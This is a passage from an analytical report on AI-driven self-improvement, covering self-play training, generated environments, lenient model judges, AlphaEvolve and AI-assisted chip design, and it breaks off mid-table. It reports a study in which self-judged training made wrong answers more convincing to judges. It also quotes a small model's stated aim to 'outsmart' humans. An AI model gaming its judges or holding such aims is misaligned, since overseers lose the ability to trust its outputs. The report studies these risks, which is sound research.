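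The audit also has weaknesses. A language model did the first round of coding. When Chen and colleagues had a person independently code a random sample of 30 papers, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Most of the remaining papers never had a human check. The errors seem to have made the field look better than it is. Among the human-coded papers that call their systems recursive, only 45 per cent used unseen tasks and 14 per cent had evaluated reruns. The figure of 4 in 26 for improver comparisons is more reliable because an independent coder checked them. But it describes only what researchers reported, and a missing swap test doesn't mean that the improver failed to improve. The search also leaves out similar work that doesn't use the phrase and work that companies haven't published.

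One of the four matched comparisons is encouraging for those who expect recursion to work. In a test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver worked on one copy of a released system and an updated improver worked on an identical copy. With equal budgets and sealed test data, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The gain was therefore almost 50% larger after one round of improving the improver. Showing that such gains compound would require repeating the test over several generations and finding that the advantage grows.

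An older system, STOP, shows how much the answer can depend on the underlying model. It uses a language model to improve the program that does the improving, then compares the old and new versions on the same tasks. The new version was better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model of the same period. A swap test that finds no difference with one generation of models may therefore need repeating with the next.

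## Generating training data: models that set and check their own problems

Changing a model's weights, rather than its scaffold, requires training data, and AI systems can now produce some of it. Much recent training uses problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. This method doesn't require worked solutions, but someone has to supply the problems and the answer key. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single language model invents the problems itself and learns to solve them.

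### One cycle of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Every problem concerns a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces from it. The system hides one of these and asks the model to supply it. If the output is missing, the model has to work through the program. If the input is missing, it has to search for one that fits, and if the program is missing, it has to write one from examples. A cycle goes like this:

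1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. The prompt tells it to make the new problem different from the old ones.
2. A code executor, which is an ordinary Python interpreter with some safety checks, runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The output of a valid program completes the answer key.
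3. The same model tries to solve the problem with one part hidden.
4. The executor checks the answer. Any input that leads to the right output counts as correct, and a program that the model writes has to work on examples it hasn't seen.
5. The system rewards the model for both roles, proposer and solver, and updates the one set of weights that they share.

The method depends on the second step. The model doesn't need to work out the answer to its own problem, because running the program produces it. Running a program is easy for a computer, but finding which input led to a given output can be hard.

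In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model proposed a program that adds up a list of numbers one by one, looks for two running totals that differ by a target, and returns the earlier total. The output was 1, and the model had to find an input that would produce it. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so the program returns nothing. After more failed guesses it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are now 2, 1 and 2, the last two differ by 1, and the program returns 1. This wasn't the input the model had originally proposed, but the answer was correct.

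The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To set the proposer's reward, the system has the model attempt the problem several times and calculates the share of attempts that succeed, s. The proposer gets 1 − s, or nothing if the attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.875 and four give 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

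The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The system started from a single program that returns its input, and according to Zhao and colleagues it didn't need even that. But the underlying models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

### How good the generated problems were

The main test used three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, weighting the two subjects equally. The overall score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its maths average from 23.9 to 39.1, although the system had never set it a conventional maths problem. The best rival in the comparison, ORZ, had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems and scored 48.6 overall.

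ORZ, however, started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that version, the Absolute Zero Reasoner reached only 46.8, behind ORZ and barely ahead of another model trained on 8,500 curated problems. From the coding version, it did clearly better than a model that scored 44.3 after training on 22,000 curated coding problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, self-made problems added 3.2 points and curated ones added 4.5. On this evidence, the generated problems were about as useful as curated ones. That would still matter a great deal to a developer, because a model can keep writing problems for as long as someone pays for the computing.

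The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. If that trend continued, better models would gain more from training themselves, as a feedback loop requires, but three small models from one family are weak evidence that it will. Another result from the same work is less favourable to recursion. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The proposer is the closest thing in this system to an improver, and training it to propose better problems accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

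These gains are hard to convert into equivalent days of algorithmic progress. The untrained coding model with 14 billion parameters scored 40.1, no higher than the one with 7 billion, so extra training compute doesn't explain differences on this scale well. The smallest model allows a usable comparison. After self-training it scored 40.7, about level with the untrained 7-billion model. If both had first learned from the same amount of text, the larger one took about 2.3 times as much compute to train. That is equivalent to about 280 days at r = 3 or 135 at r = 10, before subtracting the compute used for self-training. The gain is much smaller, and sometimes negative, when the method is compared with reinforcement learning on curated problems rather than, as here, with no reinforcement learning.

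Zhao and colleagues also raise a safety concern, because the Llama version occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few strange sentences from a small model are weak evidence, but no person had chosen what the model practised on.

### From problems to whole environments

An agent that books travel or repairs software needs an environment to act in, because it can't learn much from puzzles about short programs. *AutoGym* (2026) describes three parts of such an environment: a task, an executable world to attempt it in, and a verifier that checks whether the attempt succeeded. Building these by hand takes a lot of work, so several groups have had language models build them. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had models clone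 real websites. Agents can make mistakes in a copy without harming anyone, and a program with access to the copy's internals can check whether they completed a task. Chae and colleagues report that agents trained this way also did better on websites they hadn't seen.

The verifier is the hardest part to get right. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares three kinds on generated environments: a language model that reads the agent's actions, code that inspects the resulting database, and a language model that receives the findings of such code. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with each scored 55.5, 60.0 and 65.9 respectively on a tool-use benchmark. The combination worked best overall. Code alone was not reliably better than a language model alone, and with a 14-billion-parameter agent it did worse on all four measures. Generated environments contain faults, which can cause a rigid check to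 mark good work as failure.

The gains also look smaller when the starting model is strong. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports training Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model than those in Absolute Zero, by reinforcement learning on 1,516 generated environments. The pass rate on test tasks rose from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent, an increase that was not statistically significant. The reward on the training environments kept rising after the test score had levelled off, so the later learning did not transfer to the test tasks.

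OpenAI has described a similar loop between its models. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which the previous model helps generate data for the next, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in June 2026 that each version of Claude could one day be built by the one before it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), but this was a conditional forecast about the whole development process. Neither statement specifies what share of training data comes from models or how much capability that data adds, so outsiders can't tell whether this route is already important at the largest companies.

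### Narrower models and lenient judges

The best-known objection to training on generated data is model collapse. The concern comes from experiments in which each generation of a model learned mostly from the previous one's output. Suppose a pattern makes up one in a thousand examples, and a model generates a thousand examples for its successor. The chance that the pattern never appears is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the successor and later generations have nothing to learn it from. Over many rounds, rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Chen and colleagues accept in their audit that recursive data generation and self-play can narrow a model or make it worse.

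The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data in the mix, which preserves rare patterns, and check generated answers against something outside the model, which removes errors that would otherwise accumulate. This seems right about the extreme case. But a code executor only tests whether an answer is correct, and a set of correct answers can still be narrow. The Absolute Zero Reasoner encouraged variety separately, by showing the model its earlier problems. When Zhao and colleagues stopped doing this, the model's maths average fell by about 5 points.

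*LegoEnv* contains a recent example of narrowing. Every generated request required the agent to change some data, so the training never rewarded an agent for recognising when to do nothing. After supervised training, two of the weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of this ability. One model's score on conversations with several turns also fell, from 63.3 to 54.1. The cause was a gap in the task design rather than repeated copying, and someone who noticed the gap could fill it. A company that let models design most of its training tasks would need a way to notice such gaps.

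When no program can check an answer, developers may let a language model judge it, but the judge may accept wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school maths problems. Each model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at about 20 per cent.

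Zhou also showed wrong answers from before and after training to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones. This copy could not have become more generous, so the training had made the mistakes more convincing. A panel of judges from three model families did little better, accepting about 65 per cent of the wrong answers on average across three runs even when all three had to agree. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between judge and key did not grow.

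Accuracy was so low in the main experiment because Zhou had made the models answer without reasoning first. When they could reason, accuracy was 84 per cent, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model gets nearly every problem right. But the most useful training problems are those that a model usually gets wrong, as the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero reflects. If a developer selects such problems, the judge's acceptance rate can be far above true accuracy.

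For problems of this kind, Zhou found that a judge accepts about 1 per cent of wrong answers, instead of 72 per cent, if it has to commit to its own answer before using the one it is judging. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On problems it can't solve, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own would also reject correct answers, which are the ones a model can learn most from.

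Sceptics of a rapid takeoff argue that some knowledge can't be generated. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the need for real-world data will limit the pace of progress, Transformer reports. Even perfect reasoning is no use if a model starts from wrong assumptions about the world. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies that AI research is a special case, because the companies that build the models also produce the relevant data, mainly examples of how people do AI research. Davidson has a point about the narrow loop, since a computer can check whether a training script runs faster. But finding out whether an idea that works in a small model will work in a very large one takes an expensive experiment, and no amount of generated data removes that cost.

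### Testing whether agents can make useful data

Research task suites mostly miss this route because they supply the data and score what the agent does with it. In MLE-bench, for example, an agent would have little use for an ability to write excellent practice problems for its successor. PostTrainBench allows generated data but grades the trained model, so its scores can't distinguish good data from well-chosen training settings.

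*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to make that separation. An agent has to improve a fixed model, the untuned base version of Qwen3.5-35B, by choosing what it trains on. In each round the agent studies the model's failures, builds a set of training examples and submits it with a few permitted settings. A shared service trains the model by LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added weights, and returns the model's scores and a record of what it did. The agent then revises its data or stops. It has a nominal 16 hours and $500 of training services, and it may not train on the test tasks. It chooses one of its trained models for the final score.

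The table gives the final scores in per cent. The benchmark includes three versions of SWE-bench, science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition maths (AIME) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench).

| Test | Before training | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
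| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The agents raised the score in 20 of 24 cases, and some of the gains are far too large to be noise. But the agents were not responsible for all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the reasoning and tool use that the model learned to imitate, whichever agent was in charge, and an untuned model will probably gain something from copying a much stronger one. Meng and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they used the same tasks to choose between trained models and to compute the final score.

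They stress that agents often find improvements but don't reliably build on them. In 14 of the 24 cases, a later attempt beat the first. In the 23 cases where the agent carried on after its best attempt, the last attempt was worse than the best 18 times and equal to it five times. These counts are less informative than they seem, because an attempt after the best one can't beat it by definition, and noisy scores would produce many of the 14 improvements even if the agents learned nothing. If a run consists of n equally good attempts, the best score comes after the first attempt with probability (n − 1)/n. The runs had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so chance alone would give roughly 16 to 20 such cases out of 24, or fewer if many scores were tied. Individual runs are better evidence that feedback can help. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 per cent for eight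 attempts and then jumped to 55 per cent.

Meng and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, designed the training data for another copy of itself, again with Claude Opus 4.8 available to generate examples. The target was SWE-bench Pro, on which the unmodified model scored 33 per cent. The agent's first scored attempt reached only 8 per cent because its conversion program had dropped part of every conversation. It found the fault, changed its data and reached 21 per cent. To test whether training itself was lowering the score, it then trained for a single step on one tiny example, which should have left the model's weights almost unchanged. That version scored 22 per cent, the best of the run, so 12 hours of work on the data achieved no more than that single step. The 11-point drop after so little training suggests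 that something in the set-up may have lowered the scores of all the trained versions, although chance could explain part of the difference on 100 tasks.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the data directly, without training a model on it. Each agent sees a task from an existing suite, along with records of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempting it. The agent then has to write one new task with an environment and a verifier. The new task counts as usable if it is sound, isn't a copy, and has the right difficulty, meaning that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it in one to four of six attempts. The score also depends on whether the new task provokes the same kinds of behaviour as the original.

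With 45 minutes per task, none of five leading agents scored above 0.20 out of 1. They were good at targeting weaknesses, but only 15 to 25 per cent of their tasks were of the right difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, got the difficulty right most often but came last because more than half of those tasks failed the checks for soundness and originality. The easiest way to match the difficulty of an existing task is to stay very close to it, which makes the new task less original.

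When Luo and colleagues gave the top agent, Kimi K3, 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. An agent has to run another model on a task to learn how hard the task is for that model, then adjust it, and 45 minutes leaves little time for this. Similarly, when Claude Sonnet 5 used its maximum reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified in RSIBench-Data, it built a training set with three times as many examples, and the final score rose from 35 to 52 per cent, though in a single run. A short test can therefore make an agent look incapable of work that it does fairly well with more time.

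A usable task from Kimi K3 cost about $12 at either time limit. At that price, a collection as large as the one in *LegoEnv* would cost about $18,000 for the writing agent, plus the cost of running the target model to test the difficulty. This is a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models, so price is unlikely to limit this route. Many agents can also write tasks at once. It is less certain how useful the tasks are, because Luo and colleagues did not train a model on them, and a task that exposes a weakness may not help to repair it.

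## Getting more from existing machines: AlphaEvolve at Google

Besides improving scaffolds and training sets, AI can get more work out of the machines a developer already has, by speeding up the programs that run on them or by leaving less of their capacity idle. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. By then Google had used it on its data centres, its training software and a chip design. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how the agent works and report the gains in *AlphaEvolve*.

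### How AlphaEvolve searches

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer provides a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts it may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that tests any version of the program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve stores programs and their scores in a database. To make a new version, it draws one program to edit and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the result. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones, and kept the weights of both models fixed.

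Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve doesn't always edit the best program. Its method for selecting programs is based on two older techniques. One is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, not just the best overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions length and complexity as traits that can distinguish the kinds. The other technique divides the programs into "islands", populations that evolve largely separately.

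Evaluating candidate programs can take most of the computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, and AlphaEvolve can discard weak ones early with tests that need little computing. Results on a mathematical test problem got worse when they removed the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, and also when a small model made all the proposals. Better models should therefore make AlphaEvolve better at this kind of work, and this would form a feedback loop if AlphaEvolve's discoveries also make the models better.

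### Results inside Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler named Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processor cores are free, and engineers call such cores stranded. Borg already had a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. AlphaEvolve started from that rule and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

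Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.5 and the score is −5.8. The rule favours A because its score is higher. On B, the job would leave 18 cores free with only 8 gigabytes of memory between them.

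AlphaEvolve found the rule using a simulator based on records of past workloads. Google tested the rule on more recent workloads, deployed it across the whole fleet, and then measured that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A measurement after deployment is better evidence than a simulation, although Google made both. But the rule considers only processor capacity and memory, not the specialised chips that train large models, so it's unclear how much of the recovered capacity is useful for AI.

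AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A large matrix multiplication runs faster when a program cuts it into smaller blocks, called tiles, that fit the chip's memory and arithmetic units. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using timings on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips. Google had collected matrix shapes from users, and it used half of them to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule that experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineering work on such a kernel to days, from several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks according to the announcement.

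AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU. The designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming chip. However, the software that turns a circuit description into a physical design had independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the finished chip would probably have omitted them anyway.

The last of the four engineering results concerns attention, the operation a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for one model running on graphics processors.

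| Change | Gain | In use? | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | 0.7% of fleet computing resources | Yes, across the fleet | Google, by measurement after deployment |
| Tiling rule for a training kernel | Kernel 23% faster; Gemini training time 1% lower | Yes | Google, by timing on its own chips |
| TPU circuit | Fewer bits; no figure published | Accepted into a chip design | Google's chip designers, for correctness |
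| Attention code | Kernel 32% faster; surrounding code 15% faster | No deployment reported | Google, by timing; human experts, for correctness |

### The gains in equivalent days

Only the scheduling rule and the tiling rule have been deployed and also have a figure for their overall effect. The scheduling rule's 0.7 per cent gain in usable compute is a factor of 1.007, and the tiling rule's 1 per cent cut in training time is a factor of 1/0.99, or 1.010. Together they give a factor of about 1.017, which is worth about 6 days of algorithmic progress at threefold yearly growth (r = 3), or 3 days at tenfold growth. The tiling rule alone is worth about 3 days at threefold growth. The combined estimate is generous, because the recovered capacity may not all be as useful for AI as training chips are.

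These gains took more than a year to find and deploy, so they added less than 2 per cent to the pace of progress. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

For AI to double the pace of progress at threefold annual growth, its small savings would have to compound to a factor of three every year. That would take about 65 pairs of gains like Google's, or more than one pair a week. At tenfold growth, it would take about 135 pairs a year.

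### Later results

AlphaEvolve has since moved from pilot projects to routine use at Google, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. At the payments company Klarna, it doubled the training speed of one of the company's largest transformer models. On the common scale, a doubling corresponds to 230 days at threefold annual growth or 110 at tenfold, but Klarna's training code had probably been tuned much less than Gemini's. The update contains no new figure for Google's whole fleet, and Google Cloud, which now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, still cites the 2025 figures of 0.7, 23 and 1 per cent.

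Compilers are another target, because a better compiler improves every program that passes through it. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule by which LLVM, a widely used compiler, decides when to copy a function's code into the place that calls it. After a day and a half, the new rule made a Google search program 5.23 per cent smaller than LLVM's own rule did. Making programs faster was much harder. Starting from a rule that never copies anything, the search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4 per cent slower than LLVM. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to beat LLVM after about a week from the same start, and succeeded only when it began with the older model's best rule. Program size can be measured exactly with little computation, while speed measurements are noisy and need much more, which probably explains much of the difference.

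In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI reports a larger saving in serving, which means running its models for customers. It credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve its serving software, which cut the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Engineers might have achieved some or all of that saving without the model. Lower serving costs don't reduce the compute needed for training, but they can free machines for it. If a company splits its compute equally between serving and training, and the saving lets it move 20 per cent of its serving machines to training, its training compute rises by a fifth. That is worth about 61 days of growth at threefold a year, or 29 days at tenfold, so the saving could matter far more than the 1 per cent that Google saved on training. If customers use the freed machines instead, training gains nothing.

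### Where the ceilings lie

Speeding up one program can save at most that program's share of the total running time. Making a kernel 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. Since this saved 1 per cent of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the kernel's running time to zero, the gain would have been worth only about 18 days at threefold growth, or 9 at tenfold.

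The hardware also limits these gains. Every chip has a maximum number of operations per second, so a kernel that runs at 50 per cent of this peak can at most double in speed. In practice it will gain less, because chips also spend time moving data. If a whole training run went from 50 to 70 per cent of peak, it would gain a factor of 1.4, worth 112 days at threefold growth or 53 at tenfold. That would leave less room for further tuning. Gains from scheduling are limited too, because a company can't recover more capacity than it wastes. If 10 per cent of a fleet were stranded, recovering all of it would be worth about 35 days at threefold growth.

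*CAKE* (2026), a project in which agents evolve kernels for Nvidia's B200 chips, includes a kernel with little room left for improvement. Across four matrix shapes, its small matrix-multiplication kernel was on average 1.33 times as fast as the reference version. On one shape, it was at first 6 per cent slower than the reference, and after further work it was only 2 per cent faster.

These hardware limits apply to a fixed calculation on a fixed chip, so an algorithm that needs fewer operations can get around them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. This saves 2 per cent of the multiplications, but it is a mathematical result rather than a production kernel. A new chip also raises the limits, but its software usually has to be tuned again. Agents that do this in days instead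 of months would let a company make good use of new chips sooner. OpenAI's coding agent Codex already helps engineers write such code, according to AMD, a chip company that works with OpenAI. The two companies are still researching how to automate more of the work on kernels, compilers and system settings.

Progress towards the ceilings also depends on people, because AlphaEvolve can improve only what an automatic evaluator can score, and somebody has to write the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. A kernel's speed is easier to define than many mathematical goals, so this work may take less time in a data centre. Novikov and colleagues expect early successes to persuade more people to set up problems with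 automatic evaluators. A model that wrote good evaluators would reduce the delay more than one that only proposed better edits.

### Kernels in tests, fleets in company records

Tests already cover one part of this route, kernels, fairly well. RE-Bench includes a prefix-sum task, and OpenAI has KernelGen. On JaxBench, a public benchmark for TPU kernels, *MaxKernel* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 1.62 times over code from Google's standard compiler. Developers have similar evidence from production. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times in one case study, with development time falling from weeks to hours.

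Outsiders can set an agent nearly the same task as Google's. *Waypoint* (2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open-source program of the same type as AlphaEvolve, to find tiling rules for ordinary processors. It scores each rule by how close it comes to the best tile sizes found by exhaustive search. A test like this can measure a kernel speedup such as AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent, but calculating the resulting 1 per cent cut in training time also requires knowing how much of a real training run is spent in that kernel.

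Fleet scheduling is harder to test from outside. AlphaEvolve needed a simulator built on Google's records of workloads and capacity. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol helps engineers analyse production traffic, find imbalances and try out new ways to distribute requests. OpenAI says the resulting changes in load balancing alone "dramatically reduced the cost of serving our models". An outside evaluator could test an agent's scheduling skill by asking it to pack an invented workload onto simulated machines. But how much compute this skill frees depends on how much the company was wasting beforehand, which the evaluator can't learn without access to the company's records.

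## Designing better chips: OpenAI's models on Jalapeño and AMD processors

Tuning software can at best bring a chip up to its limits, and raising those limits takes a new chip. Language models now do some of the design work. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom AI chip, developed with the chip maker Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026. It is an inference chip, so it runs trained models and doesn't train new ones. In a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño and in processors from AMD. The post also compares several generations of models on a test of processor design.

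### From an architecture to an installed chip

A new chip goes through roughly eight steps:

1. **Architecture.** Engineers decide what the chip should do well and divide it into computing units, memory and connections.
2. **RTL.** They describe the circuits in register-transfer-level code, usually in a language such as Verilog. The code looks like an ordinary program, but its parts all run at once, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, because they stand for circuits that operate at the same time.
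3. **Verification.** They look for errors in the design, mostly by simulating it. This continues alongside the later steps.
4. **Synthesis.** Software turns the RTL into logic gates, using a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells.
5. **Physical design.** Engineers and their tools place the circuits, route the wires between them, and check that every signal arrives in time. The result is a complete blueprint.
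6. **Tape-out.** The company sends the blueprint to a factory.
7. **Bring-up.** The first chips come back. Engineers test them, write software for them and, if necessary, order a corrected version.
8. **Deployment.** The factory produces the chip in volume, and data centres install it.

Chip designers trade power, performance and area (PPA) against one another. A faster circuit usually uses more power or takes up more silicon, so a gain in PPA means improving one of the three while losing less than usual on the other two.

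AI first became common in the later steps. In March 2020, Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, launched a reinforcement-learning tool that learns from earlier design runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. Language models then spread to RTL and verification, which consist largely of writing code, and newer agents can operate the design software. People still decide on the architecture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. One likely reason is that an architecture's value depends on which models people will want to run years later, so nobody can score it quickly. With a rewritten circuit, a computer can quickly check whether it still behaves correctly and estimate its size and speed.

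The chip industry has a strong incentive to automate design. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that chip complexity grows by roughly 50 per cent a year and design productivity by about 20 per cent. At those rates, the work needed to design a new chip grows by 25 per cent a year and doubles in about three years. Some of the work AI saves will therefore only keep design times from getting longer.

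Google's AlphaChip was the best-known use of AI in chip design before language models, and the dispute over its results is a reason for caution about later claims. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where a chip's large blocks go, a task called floorplanning. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google's researchers claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques often did better, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Google's researchers replied that the group had used far less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips, as the original work had.

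Outsiders couldn't repeat the original comparison because Google's chip designs are secret. According to Tom's Hardware, Google DeepMind had used AlphaChip for three generations of its TPUs by 2024. That is good evidence that its engineers found AlphaChip useful, but it doesn't show that it beats a well-run conventional tool. The dispute was mostly about whether the baseline was fair, and the same question applies to OpenAI's results.

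### Smaller circuits in Jalapeño

OpenAI's models worked on Jalapeño's RTL, which was easier because the engineers wrote more than half of the chip's core with XLS, an open-source system that began at Google. XLS lets engineers describe a circuit in code similar to ordinary programming code, then converts that description to Verilog. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or generate part of the design and then check the result. By the end of the project, forerunners of GPT-6 Astra could work on Verilog directly.

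The team estimates that the models' proposed changes cut standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit, which performs many operations in parallel, and by about 10 per cent in the matrix unit. The savings came from many small circuits. One redesigned multiplier used about 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The models also changed how the vector unit divides calculations into stages. A chip has to store intermediate results between stages, so moving the boundaries can reduce the storage it needs.

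OpenAI measured the multiplier's smaller area in synthesis. This makes the saving more convincing than the one from AlphaEvolve's change to Google's TPU, which the synthesis software also found by itself.

OpenAI says Jalapeño's first chips confirmed that the changes work. A working chip shows that the new circuits are correct, but not how much area they saved, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño without them. The percentages depend on the human baseline OpenAI chose. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models started from components that engineers had already optimised. That would make the baseline a strong one, but this claim also comes from OpenAI.

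The published figures also don't quite agree. At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI gave area reductions of 10 per cent for the matrix unit and 8 per cent for the SIMD unit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). SIMD is a common name for the kind of parallel work a vector unit does. The November figure for the vector unit is 13 per cent, but it covers only standard cells, so the two figures may measure different things. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

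OpenAI also credits its models with helping to finish the design quickly. Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest development cycle for an advanced chip of this type. The nine months exclude work done before the first RTL. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast.

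Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the norm used to be 18 months to two years. If he means the same interval, Jalapeño took 9 to 15 months less. AI probably doesn't account for most of this difference. Brockman said the search for better circuits saved weeks, Ho credits "a very talented team with the help of AI", and Broadcom did much of the physical design. The models may have saved more time elsewhere, for example in verification, but OpenAI has published no breakdown.

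Working faster also let the engineers change the design later. They were still making major changes up to the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A team that can redesign and recheck a unit quickly can put off decisions until it knows more about the models the chip will run.

### AMD's graphics and general-purpose processors

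AMD designs graphics processors (GPUs) and general-purpose processors (CPUs). Its engineers had strong commercial reasons to optimise their circuits before any OpenAI model worked on them, so AMD's designs are harder to improve than a new team's first chip.

OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 per cent in power, performance and area (PPA) on AMD's flagship GPU designs, compared with heavily optimised versions. The model rewrote circuits that calculate, control operations or move data, then used Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour and to evaluate its PPA. As with AlphaEvolve, an automatic check lets a model try many ideas, even if most are bad.

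| Result | Reported gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
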